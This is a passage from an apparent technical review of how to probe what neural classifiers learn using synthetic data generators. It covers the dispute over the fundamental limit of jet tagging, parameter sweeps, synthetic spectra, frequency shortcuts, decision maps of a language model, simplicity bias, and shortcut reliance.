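The calculation is exact for images generated by the flow, but much less reliable as an estimate for the original images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it gave a lowest possible error of 2.46%, but a published network had already reached 0.3%. On six of the 11 datasets in the comparison, the best published error was below the estimated minimum. Theisen and colleagues warn that their estimates depend on how well the flow fits the data, and it fitted CIFAR-10 poorly.

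For CIFAR-10 the error was easy to spot because a real network beat the supposed limit. If a generator instead makes the classes easier to separate than they really are, the limit will be too high. Every network will fall short of it, and people will naturally blame the networks. Particle physicists have been arguing since 2024 over whether this has happened in their field.

### The dispute over particle jets

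When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons that fly out turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists want to pick out the jets that come from top quarks from the far more numerous ordinary ones, called QCD jets after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. A top quark usually decays into three quarks, so its jet tends to have three prongs. Classifiers that separate the two kinds of jet are called taggers. A common measure of a tagger is its rejection when tuned to keep half of the top jets. A rejection of 600 means that the tagger mistakes one QCD jet in 600 for a top jet.

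Jet taggers had improved for a decade, and nobody knew how much further they could go. The usual training data, a collection called JetClass, come from a simulation that can produce jets but cannot calculate the probability of a given jet, because a huge number of hidden chains of events could have led to the same particles. Without these probabilities, the best possible performance cannot be calculated.

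Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, therefore replaced the simulation with a learned generator. They took its design from Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the language of QCD jets with transformers*, who treat a jet as a sentence and each particle as a word. The method sorts a particle's momentum across the beam into one of about 40 bins and each of its two angles into one of about 30. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, takes the particles in order of decreasing momentum and assigns a probability to every possible next particle, or to the end of the jet. The probability of the whole jet is the product

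p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) … p(x_n|x₁, …, x_(n−1)).

Geuskens and colleagues trained one transformer on 10 million top jets and another on 10 million QCD jets, then generated new jets with both. They could compute the exact likelihood ratio for these new jets, and from it the best possible ROC curve. They had first tried a diffusion model, another type of generator, but dropped it because it gave only approximate probabilities.

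They trained nine taggers on a million generated jets of each class. The best had a rejection of 608, compared with 2,941 for the likelihood ratio. Ten times more data raised one transformer tagger only from 422 to 459. The gap grew with the number of particles that the tagger could use:

| Particles per jet | Best possible rejection | Transformer tagger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 62 |
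| 20 | 548 | 189 |
| 40 | 1,515 | 317 |
| Up to 128 | 2,941 | 438 |

Geuskens and colleagues concluded that even the most advanced taggers fail to capture the complexity of jets. This conclusion is fair for the generated jets. They extended it to the simulated jets by showing that a classifier could not easily tell generated jets from the binned training jets, and they argued that the remaining differences would not change the overall conclusion.

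An earlier warning sign came from Finke and colleagues, who had trained their generators on only 600,000 jets per class. The resulting likelihood ratio did worse than an ordinary tagger on new jets but better on the jets used to train the generators. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the generators had learned peculiarities of their training jets.

#### A generator with a known answer

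Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, built an improved transformer generator and found an even larger gap, more than tenfold over much of the ROC curve. Yet the OmniLearn tagger performed about equally well on generated and simulated jets. Either both kinds of jet contained class differences that the tagger missed, or the generators had added class differences that the simulated jets lack.

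EPiC-FM, a second generator of a different type, serves as a comparison. It starts with a cloud of random points and moves them step by step along a learned flow until they form a jet. The jet's probability density can be calculated from how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the points, without bins or a fixed order of particles. On EPiC-FM's jets, OmniLearn's rejection was within a factor of two of the best possible.

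The two generators were trained on the same simulation but gave incompatible ceilings. To test whether the transformer inflated the differences between classes, Pang and colleagues retrained it on jets from EPiC-FM, for which the correct ceiling was known. An accurate model of those jets would have had the same ceiling, but the transformer's was far higher, while OmniLearn stayed close to the correct one. This is strong evidence that a transformer of this kind can create class differences that its training data do not contain.

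It had nevertheless passed the usual check for realism. The next table gives the AUC of classifiers trained to tell each generator's jets from simulated ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Pang and colleagues measured every value except those for the original transformer.

| Generator | Simulated jets used | QCD jets | Top jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke and colleagues' transformer | binned | 0.62 | about 0.7 |
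| Geuskens and colleagues' transformer | binned | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Pang and colleagues' transformer | binned | 0.556 | 0.597 |
| Pang and colleagues' transformer | original | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| EPiC-FM | original | 0.673 | 0.770 |

Binning explains the near-perfect scores in the fourth row, since OmniLearn could tell binned simulated jets from the originals just as easily. But binning made top and QCD jets slightly harder to separate, so it does not explain the inflated ceiling. When its jets were compared with the binned jets it had learned from, Pang and colleagues' transformer looked more faithful than EPiC-FM did, yet of the two, only the transformer's ceiling failed the test.

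One reason is that a small error in each class can greatly change the ceiling. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions in ten dimensions, centred at 0 and 1 on every axis. They move the centres slightly apart, to −0.1 and 1.1. Each shifted distribution is hard to tell from its original, with an AUC of about 0.6. But the distance between the centres grows from 3.16 to 3.79 standard deviations, and the best possible rejection at 50% efficiency rises from about 1,300 to about 13,500. The ceiling can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even when the AUC between generated and real samples is only 0.6.

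The check for realism also depends on a classifier, which may miss the same details that taggers miss. Pang and colleagues could measure how much the classifier missed because they used EPiC-FM as the source of the training data. OmniLearn distinguished the transformer's top jets from binned EPiC-FM jets with an AUC of 0.558, whereas the best possible classifier would have scored 0.641.

They suspect overfitting as the cause. The transformer's loss on its training jets soon fell below its loss on held-out jets, whereas EPiC-FM's two losses stayed close. When they cut the number of training jets from 10 million to 100,000, the transformer's ceiling rose by orders of magnitude and EPiC-FM's rose only slightly. If the top and QCD generators have memorised different fragments of their training jets, the likelihood ratio can use those fragments to tell the generators apart. A tagger would need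 many examples of those fragments to learn them. Consistent with this, OmniLearn's rejection rose only when it was trained on more generated jets than the generator's own training set contained, and even then it rose far less than the ceiling did.

#### What remains open

The factor of two has the same limitation as the result it was meant to correct, because it is known to be exact only for EPiC-FM's jets. OmniLearn could partly distinguish these from simulated jets. If EPiC-FM failed to reproduce subtle differences between top and QCD jets, its estimate of the best possible performance would be too low, and a tagger that missed those differences would appear close to optimal. Pang and colleagues accept that both EPiC-FM and OmniLearn may be missing such features, and that a gap between taggers and the best possible classifier could remain.

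In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) estimated a limit without using a learned generator. They trained taggers on growing amounts of simulated data and fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The constant estimates the loss with unlimited data. Given only momentum and angles for 40 particles, a tagger trained on 100 million jets performed about as well as Pang and colleagues' OmniLearn tagger, and the fit predicted further gains. Adding particle types and measurements of each particle's track lowered the limiting loss from 0.74 to 0.33, so the limit depends on the inputs. If this family of networks never learns to use some of the information in those inputs, the constant will be higher than the best possible classifier's loss.

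In July 2026, Koller and Reyes-González applied the original method to jets from three other particles, the W, Z and Higgs bosons, in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*. (Reyes-González also worked on the 2024 study.) The gap for top jets remained, but the gaps for the boson jets were much smaller and in some cases nearly closed. They suggest that top jets have a richer structure, which leaves more for taggers to learn.

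The pattern also fits the explanation that the generators exaggerate. W, Z and Higgs jets resemble QCD jets more closely, and the same error matters less when classes overlap. If the centres of the two clouds in the ten-dimensional example were 1 standard deviation apart, moving them further apart by the same distance as before would triple the best possible rejection instead of multiplying it by ten. Koller and Reyes-González found no sign of conventional overfitting in the training curves they show for top and Higgs jets. This counts against the specific cause that Pang and colleagues propose. Koller and Reyes-González do not claim a definitive value for the limit, and they note that it may depend on the choice and quality of the generator.

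*More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2026) gives a rough estimate from physics without saying which result is right. To look like a top jet, a QCD jet must split twice in the right way, with a total mass close to the top quark's and one pair of prongs with a mass close to the W boson's. The estimated chance of this is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The calculation sets several unknown factors to one and assumes that every QCD jet contains a bottom quark, so it is too coarse to decide between a rejection of 600 and one of 3,000.

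Pang and colleagues propose repeating their test with a more faithful pair of generators, which might settle the matter. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) reports that transformer generators improve steadily with size, until their jets are almost as close to real collider jets as two samples of real jets are to each other. But that comparison uses summary properties of whole jets, so a generator could do well on it and still have memorised fragments that inflate the likelihood ratio.

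## Changing one signal parameter at a time

Comparing a network with the best possible classifier gives one number for a whole dataset. To find out which property of the signal the network responds to, a researcher can run a parameter sweep. The sweep changes one generator variable in small steps, keeps the others fixed, and records the network's output at each step. When the inputs contain noise, each step needs many inputs with fresh noise, and the result is a curve that shows how often the network assigns each class.

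For the two-tone generator, we can work out the expected curves. The best rule compares the power at 5 and 12 cycles, and a network that learned frequency should behave much like it. The table shows this rule alongside the step-size shortcut, which outputs "12 cycles" whenever the average squared step between neighbouring samples exceeds 4.5. Each sweep starts from waves of amplitude 4 in noise of variance 1.

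| Variable swept | Power comparison | Step-size rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Favours 5 below 8.5 cycles and 12 above, with ties at 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 | Switches once, at about 9 cycles |
| Phase | Same answer throughout | Same answer throughout |
| Amplitude | Same answer, with more mistakes on faint waves | Answers 5 below about 3.0 and 12 above about 7.1, whatever the frequency |
| Noise variance | Same answer, with more mistakes in heavy noise | Answers 12 above about 1.9, whatever the frequency |

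Both rules switch from 5 to 12 partway through the frequency sweep, and neither changes with phase. A researcher who ran only these two sweeps might conclude that both rules use frequency, but the other two sweeps reveal the shortcut.

The ties arise because an 8-cycle wave, for example, has no power at either 5 or 12 cycles, so noise determines the answer. A 6.5-cycle wave has enough power at the nearer tone, 5 cycles, that the best rule almost always classifies it as 5. A network with a smoother curve would not be wrong, since the class definition doesn't cover 8-cycle waves.

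In the amplitude sweep, even the best rule is wrong 23% of the time at amplitude 0.25 and half the time at zero, so mistakes on faint waves do not by themselves indicate a shortcut. The best rule's mistakes fall equally on both classes, whereas the step-size rule calls every faint wave a 5-cycle wave. The best rule's error rate depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, so its amplitude and noise curves should coincide when plotted against that ratio.

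The phase sweep is most informative on faint waves. If a network stored each tone at only four evenly spaced phases, it would match a wave halfway between two of them only 71% as strongly as a wave at a stored phase. The weaker match would cause no mistakes at amplitude 4, but at amplitude 0.5 it would make the error rate rise and fall four times per cycle of phase.

Psychologists have long used sweeps of a single parameter to measure human perception. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to language models that accept images. For each spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is), the study varied the contrast, asked the model whether it could detect a pattern, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "yes" answers. The contrast at which the curve rises is the model's threshold for that frequency. With ten images per condition, a share near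 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the fitted curve is more reliable than any single measured share.

### Synthetic spectra

Chemists identify substances from spectra, which are rows of measurements with peaks at characteristic positions. X-ray diffraction, Raman scattering and nuclear magnetic resonance all produce them. Schuetzke, Szymanski and Reischl (2023), in *Validating neural networks for spectroscopic classification on a universal synthetic dataset*, built a generator that imitates what these techniques have in common. Each of its 500 classes stands for one substance and has its own list of 2 to 10 peaks with fixed positions and heights. To make an example, the generator randomly changes the position, height and width of the peaks and adds up the resulting bell curves:

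x(t) = Σ_k h_k exp(−(t − p_k)² / 2w_k²), for t = 1, 2, …, 5000,

where p_k, h_k and w_k are the position, height and width of peak k after the changes. The original list defines the class, and the random changes are nuisance factors. There is no noise or background.

Each class had 50 training examples, 10 more for deciding when to stop training, and 9 test examples. A preprint of the study, Schuetzke, Szymanski and Reischl's *A Universal Synthetic Dataset for Machine Learning on Spectroscopic Data* (2022), gives the size of the changes. In training, peaks moved by up to 50 points and their heights changed by up to 5%. The test examples were the unchanged spectrum and eight versions with shifts of 25 points, height changes of 2%, or both. According to the preprint, the researchers made the test changes smaller to prevent test spectra from different classes from overlapping. In the published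 version, their reason is that the test changes should lie within the range that the training data cover well. Without overlap, a perfect classifier would score 100%. But the test does not measure how the networks handle changes larger than those in training.

They tested eight published networks designed for X-ray diffraction or Raman spectra, training each five times from different random seeds. All eight are convolutional. Their early layers slide small filters along the spectrum to detect local patterns, and pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each short stretch. In seven of the eight, fully connected layers then weight and combine the remaining values.

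Every network classified at least 98.9% of the 4,500 test spectra correctly. In the preprint's earlier run, the lowest accuracy was 97%. The best network, CNN6, has six convolutional layers and made eight mistakes on average, while most of the others made between 10 and 40. Unusually, CNN6 had a higher error rate on its own training examples (0.5 to 0.7%) than on the test spectra (0.2%). Schuetzke and colleagues attribute this to its strong safeguards against memorisation, but the smaller changes in the test set would also lower the test error relative to the training error.

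#### Three kinds of mistake

Classes 246 and 382 share two large peaks at similar positions and heights, and class 246 also has a small third peak. The small peak had little effect on any of the eight networks, which assigned most test spectra from the two classes to 382. They classified spectra from class 246 correctly only when the largest peak had moved far enough from the position of the corresponding peak in class 382, so they were responding to its position. The networks misclassified spectra from six other pairs of classes for the same reason. Such a failure is hard to see in overall accuracy, because misclassifying all nine test spectra of one class lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points.

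The researchers suspect that training does not give small peaks enough weight. Varying the third peak's height would test this by showing how tall the peak must be before the networks use it. *XDecomposer* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a network that separates mixed diffraction patterns. When the smallest component's share of a mixture shrank, the network's accuracy in identifying components fell by 2.0 percentage points for two-substance mixtures and 8.2 points for four-substance mixtures. The paper attributes the drop to interference from stronger components, background and experimental uncertainty. Noise and background cannot explain why the networks missed the third peak of class 246, because the synthetic spectra contain neither.

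The second kind of mistake involves peaks of equal height at slightly different positions. A simple boundary separates all test spectra of classes 8 and 318, but even CNN6 got three of them wrong. Most of the misclassified test spectra lay right next to a training spectrum of the other class, which suggests that the networks had partly memorised training examples. Schuetzke and colleagues also suspect that pooling blurs the two positions together. The preprint's figures make it doubtful that pooling is harmful in general. CNN6, which reduces the 5,000 points to 78 values per filter, made the fewest mistakes, while CNN BN, which keeps 625, made the most. The preprint concluded that shrinking the input helps. Pooling could still hurt on closely spaced peaks, but showing this would require changing only the amount of pooling.

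Classes 164 and 281 have peaks at the same positions and differ only in peak height. To see how the networks separated them, the researchers drew decision maps with the relevant peak's position on one axis and its height on the other, colouring each point by the class the network predicted. The ideal boundary is a nearly horizontal line separating lower peaks from higher ones. CNN6 came close to it. CNN2, which has two convolutional layers, produced vertical stripes, so its predictions depended on position, even though position does not distinguish these two classes. A third network, INC6, fell in between, with a rough height threshold and a lot of overlap.

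#### Testing the explanation

CNN6 was the only one of the eight networks with a nonlinear function between its fully connected layers. Without such a function, two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, so they can do no more than a single layer. Schuetzke and colleagues argue that separating classes by height takes several thresholds and that a linear layer can learn only one.

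CNN6 also differs from the other networks in its number of convolutional layers and its safeguards against memorisation, so the maps alone can't show that the nonlinear function made the difference. The researchers therefore built a harder dataset of 27 classes, nine for each kind of mistake, and trained the networks on it with and without a nonlinear function (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). Adding ReLU raised accuracy considerably overall, and CNN6 remained the best at close to 90%. This is good evidence that the nonlinear function helps, but weaker evidence for the argument about thresholds. One threshold on the height of one peak would separate classes 164 and 281, so the linear networks may have failed to learn a rule they could have expressed.

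Three networks still did badly. Two of them, CNN BN and Resnet, use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a group of examples. The third, VGG, uses dropout in its convolutional layers. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The researchers removed or moved these components, and added them to CNN6 to see whether it would get worse. The table gives the median accuracy over five training runs.

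| Network | With the component | Change made | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN BN | 52.47% | Batch normalisation removed | 58.64% |
| Resnet | 3.70% | Batch normalisation removed, fully connected layers with ReLU added | 80.74% |
| VGG | 68.52% | Dropout moved to the fully connected layers | 83.95% |
| CNN6 with batch normalisation added | 67.90% | Batch normalisation removed | 85.19% |
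| CNN6 with dropout in its convolutional layers | 79.63% | Dropout moved to the fully connected layers | 85.19% |

Resnet's original score is exactly what guessing among 27 classes would give, even though it did reasonably well on the 500-class dataset. Its recovery is hard to interpret because two things changed at once. The CNN6 comparison is easier to interpret and shows that batch normalisation lowered the score by about 17 percentage points. The researchers suggest that rescaling may distort the relative peak heights, because the average and spread of a mostly zero spectrum depend heavily on peak widths. They didn't test this separately.

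High average scores on synthetic spectra are still common. *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction* (2026) trained 200 networks, each to recognise one crystalline substance, and reported a mean accuracy of 98.0% on simulated patterns. On the 500-class dataset, a network could score at least that high while ignoring a peak that defined a class.

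Using peak position instead of height is not always a fault, because in real diffraction measurements heights can change a lot with the orientation of the grains in a sample. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) suggests that its networks could still recognise the arrangement of peaks in measured patterns with badly distorted heights, although they were right only 7% of the time on the worst patterns and 11% on the better ones. In the synthetic benchmark, the designers chose to make peak height part of the class definition.

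### Keeping and removing frequency bands

Some generator variables have no natural scale to sweep along, but researchers can remove parts of the signal and see whether the answer changes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, did this with images of 32 by 32 pixels built from waves. They divided the possible spatial frequencies into four bands, from coarse to fine, and made four datasets, each with a different special band. Every dataset had the same four classes:

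- C0 used the three other bands and contained a fixed pattern of eight frequencies.
- C1 used the three other bands without the pattern.
- C2 used all four bands.
- C3 used only the special band.

Earlier work had found that networks trained to predict continuous quantities learn low frequencies first. Wang and colleagues tested whether this holds for classification by tracking each class's F1 score over the first 500 training steps. The score is high when a network finds most images of a class and rarely assigns other images to it. The network learned C3 first in all four datasets, even when C3 contained only the finest band. The order of learning therefore depended on which class was easiest to tell apart. The researchers changed only which band was special, so the comparison is close to varying a single parameter.

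After training, the researchers removed two of the four bands from the test images. In the datasets whose special bands were the coarsest and the finest, accuracy on C2 changed by only −1 and +1 percentage points, respectively. Accuracy on C0 also stayed about the same with only part of its pattern left. Three other network designs behaved similarly. Since C2 was designed to contain all four bands, the researchers concluded that the networks use "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a class.

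The results show that the networks did not need all the bands, but they may still have used a correct rule. C2 is the only class that combines the special band with others, so under the generator's definition, the special band and one other are enough to identify it. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger when the removed bands include the special one, because C1 and C2 then consist of the same bands. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) reports frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet photographs, including transformers.

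### Mapping a language model's decisions

When each input is just two numbers, a decision map can cover the whole plane. A researcher runs the classifier on every point of a grid and colours each point by its predicted label. This requires no access to the classifier's weights, so it also works for language models that are available only through text. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) used such grids to show how a model classifies new points when its prompt contains labelled examples.

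Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. They generated 20 two-dimensional tasks with known class boundaries, such as spirals, checkerboards and concentric rings. For each task, the prompt contained 60 labelled points, and the model labelled a 20-by-20 grid of other points without using tools. They repeated this ten times with the grid points in a different order and took the most common answer at each point.

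They then compared the maps with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which predicts a label from nearby labelled points and gives closer ones more weight. It agreed with the language model on 91.6% of grid points, and most of the disagreements lay near class boundaries. A rule that copies the label of the single nearest point agreed on 91.0%. This suggests that the model classifies points by their distance to the examples, at least in two dimensions. The comparison doesn't show which computation the model uses, because two different methods matched its maps almost equally well and any two accurate classifiers will agree far from the boundaries.

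The maps were more informative than the model's account of its rule. In a separate run on the same tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked the model to state its rule as a formula and drew the boundary that the formula implies. The stated rule did not match the true structure in 14 of 20 tasks. In four of these 14, the model's predictions were still largely right.

A grid with G points along each of d dimensions has G^d points, so maps quickly become impractical as dimensions are added. Twenty points per side means 400 points in two dimensions, 8,000 in three and about ten trillion in ten. For larger tables, the researchers used sweeps. They multiplied the columns of 11 datasets by random matrices to produce tables of different widths. The language model was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. In a more controlled version, they spread the two-dimensional tasks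 over up to 64 columns, so that every extra column was a mixture of the original two. The language model still got rapidly worse, while the other methods stayed level or improved. No standard classifier resembled the language model on the full-width tables, and the highest agreement was 64.8%.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also rounded the numbers to fewer decimal places and asked for fewer labels at a time. Neither change made a difference, and moving the classes further apart helped the language model only a little, so they reject all three as explanations for its poor performance. However, these sweeps used datasets with 4 to 60 columns, and on the wider ones the number of columns may already have been the main obstacle. The results therefore don't rule out a larger effect of rounding or class separation in narrow tables.

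### Structure and features in graphs

A generator can also switch a whole source of information on or off. Graph data have two such sources, the features of each node (point) and the pattern of links between nodes. Graph neural networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, and researchers often attribute these networks' success to the links. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) tests when that explanation holds.

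Karn and Jensen's generator makes graphs of two classes. In one class the nodes form a clique, where nearly every node links to every other, and in the other they form a star, where the nodes link to a central node. The structure therefore always predicts the class. In one version of the dataset the node features clearly differ between the classes, in another the generator corrupts 20% of them, and in a third they are pure noise. Karn and Jensen trained three graph networks and a plain network that averages the node features and ignores the links.

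All four networks were nearly perfect when the features were clear, so accuracy could not show whether the graph networks used the links. When the features were pure noise, the plain network did no better than chance. The graph networks did substantially better, which they could do only by using the links. Shuffling the clear features among all the nodes had a similar effect.

This shows that graph networks can use links when links are the only useful information. It is less clear how well they use them. Karn and Jensen report an advantage over the plain network of up to 20% when features are noisy or random. If that figure covers the pure-noise version, where the plain network scores about 50%, the graph networks reached 70% at most. Counting links would separate cliques from stars almost perfectly, so 70% would be well below the best possible accuracy.

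The synthetic datasets also lack a version in which only the features predict the class, which would show whether a graph network can ignore irrelevant links. The researchers came closer to this with real data when they randomly rewired the links in a popular collection of fake-news graphs, and accuracy stayed above 90%. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) found the opposite on another dataset, where 77.7% of links joined nodes of the same class. Replacing all node features with noise left a graph network's accuracy intact, while a logistic regression that used only the features fell from an F1 score of 0.83 to 0.08. Whether a graph network relies on features or links evidently depends on the data. In the synthetic version with clear features, both predict the label, so finding out which one the network relies on would require graphs in which they predict different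 labels.

### What single sweeps miss

A sweep covers only the variables that someone thought to vary. Schuetzke and colleagues left out noise and background because earlier studies had found these networks robust to them. They also moved each peak independently, so their tests don't show how the networks would respond to strain in a real crystal, which shifts the peaks together in a fixed relation. Similarly, the two-tone sweeps would not show directly that a network ignores the second half of the window, because every wave fills the whole window. To test this directly, the generator would need to vary where the wave begins and ends.

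Single sweeps also miss interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. One example is the step-size rule applied to 5-cycle waves, starting from an amplitude of 4 and a noise variance of 1. Raising only the amplitude to 5.5 makes the rule misclassify about 0.5% of the waves, and raising only the noise variance to 1.3 makes it misclassify about 1%. With both changes, it misclassifies about 18%, while the power comparison still makes practically no mistakes.

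Interactions matter even more when a class depends on how two variables compare. *Are GNNs doomed by the topology of their input graph?* (2025) generated graphs in which two nodes are linked with probability 0.5 if they belong to the same group and 0.1 otherwise. The study varied each probability between 0.1 and 0.9 while holding the other fixed. The links carry information about the groups only when the two probabilities differ, but varying them separately covers only two lines in the plane of possible combinations. This misses graphs in which links are rare within groups and common between them. The node features had 1,024 dimensions, and the class averages differed by one standard deviation in each, which puts the class centres 32 standard deviations apart. A network could therefore identify the groups perfectly from the features alone.

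Removing one component at a time has a related weakness. Wang and colleagues ranked the frequencies in photographs by how much the loss rose when they removed each one alone. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing either leaves the other available, so both can rank low even though the network needs one of them.

Testing every combination of variables soon requires a lot of computation. Five variables with ten values each require 50 settings in separate sweeps and 100,000 in a full grid. A method that takes less computation is to draw all the variables at random from wide ranges, run the network on some tens of thousands of inputs, and train a small decision tree to predict the network's mistakes from the generator's saved values. If the tree shows that mistakes cluster where waves are both loud and noisy, a finer grid over those two variables can then map the boundary.

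## Putting two predictive features in conflict

A conflict test shows which of two predictive features a network uses. The researcher trains the network on data where both features predict the label, then tests it on inputs where they predict different labels.

The two-tone generator can produce such data. Suppose that frequency always matches the class, and that in 95% of the training examples the 5-cycle waves have amplitude 1 and the 12-cycle waves have amplitude 4. The other 5% have the opposite amplitudes. The test set contains only 5-cycle waves with amplitude 4 and 12-cycle waves with amplitude 1. A network that classifies by frequency gets practically all of them right, while one that classifies by amplitude gets practically all of them wrong. On held-out data with the training set's 95/5 split, their scores differ by only about five percentage points.

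Only the exceptions in the training data give a network a reason to prefer frequency over loudness. A network that follows loudness misclassifies them, which it could have avoided by following frequency.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which many features predict the label but differ in complexity. Each input normally has 50 coordinates, and each coordinate follows one of three patterns:

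- In a linear block, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them.
- A noisy linear block is the same except that some examples, 10% by default, fall between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class. The best possible accuracy is then 95%.
- In a k-slab block, the classes alternate along k separate stretches of the line.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best accuracy using that feature alone. A linear coordinate needs one piece, a 5-slab coordinate four and a 7-slab coordinate six. One dataset combines a linear coordinate with 49 5-slab coordinates, and another combines a 5-slab coordinate with 49 7-slab ones. In both datasets, every coordinate predicts the label perfectly.

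To see which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's value in each test example with its value from another random example. The new value indicates the wrong class about half the time. If the network depends only on that coordinate, its accuracy falls to chance, and if it never uses it, its output stays the same.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks did no better than guessing when the researchers randomised the simplest coordinate. Randomising the other 49 together had no effect on the predicted classes. The result was the same for a wide network trained with one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too difficult to learn.

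Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that place a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, even though one of the four designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Every feature in these datasets is fully predictive, so a network can ignore most of them without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. In another test, a noisy linear coordinate predicts the label only 95% of the time, while each of the 7-slab coordinates beside it is always right. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% after the researchers randomised the noisy coordinate. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help. The networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of their training examples, more than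 they could have fitted using the noisy coordinate alone, so they had presumably memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slabs.

The paper also proves a result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear coordinate, a 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. With d coordinates in all, the weights on the linear one grow to roughly √d times the size of the weights on the slab, which hardly move from their random starting values. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps in which only the first layer is trained, so it doesn't rule out that a network would learn the slab coordinate later.

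Averaging several independently trained networks and training on deliberately disturbed inputs are common ways to make networks more reliable, but neither removed the preference for the simple feature. Averaging failed because each network used that same feature. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) had more success on the stacked pictures by training networks in successive rounds. Probes of the middle layers recovered much more about the photographs in late-round networks than in early-round ones. However, ensembles trained this way did not beat ordinary ensembles on images from a different distribution.

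### Separate controls for predictivity and availability

A noisy linear block is both simpler and less predictive than a 7-slab block. Hermann and colleagues built a generator that controls these two properties separately. They call them availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature, and predictivity, meaning how often the feature alone gives the right label.

The generator starts with two latent variables, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core (intended) feature. For a class y of −1 or +1,

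z_s = y μ_s + ε_s and z_c = y μ_c + ε_c,

where ε_s and ε_c are normal noise terms with variance one and correlation σ. The sign of each variable is the best guess at the class from that variable alone. Its predictivity ρ is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04.

The network receives 100 numbers that contain both variables:

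x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α is the amplification of each feature. The generator adds no further noise to x, so a classifier can undo the amplification by using smaller weights. Changing α therefore changes availability without changing the best possible accuracy. The second control, nesting (η), passes a feature through η layers of a random network before the generator adds it to the input. More layers make the feature harder to recover.

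#### Some use of the shortcut is optimal

When two normal clouds have the same spread, the Bayes-optimal classifier is a weighted sum of the variables. For this generator, the best weights are proportional to

μ_c − σμ_s for the core feature and μ_s − σμ_c for the shortcut.

With predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, and a correlation of 0.6, the best weights are 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66 and 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27, respectively. A classifier that ignored the shortcut would discard useful information. The shortcut's best weight would be zero if its predictivity fell to about 0.78, and negative below that, because the shortcut would then be more useful for cancelling noise in the core feature than for predicting the class.

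Since some reliance on the shortcut is correct, Hermann and colleagues measure the excess. They run the classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, half of which put the two features in conflict, and calculate

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where n is the number of grid points and ŷ is 1 if the classifier chooses the positive class and 0 otherwise. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.

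The next table applies this to four simple rules, again with predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and a correlation of 0.6. The last column gives the accuracy if the shortcut stops following the class but its noise remains correlated with the core feature's noise.

| Rule | Reliance | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy if the shortcut stops predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | −1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
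| Best rule (weights 0.66 and 0.27) | −0.67 | 90.7% | 84.1% |
| Equal weights | −0.19 | 90.2% | 76.3% |
| Shortcut only | +1 | 85.0% | 50.0% |

The first three rules are within one percentage point of each other on ordinary data. The rule with equal weights has a shortcut bias of −0.19 + 0.67 = 0.48.

#### What increases the bias

Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. The same happened with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. Networks also relied more on a feature nested behind few random layers than on one nested behind many.

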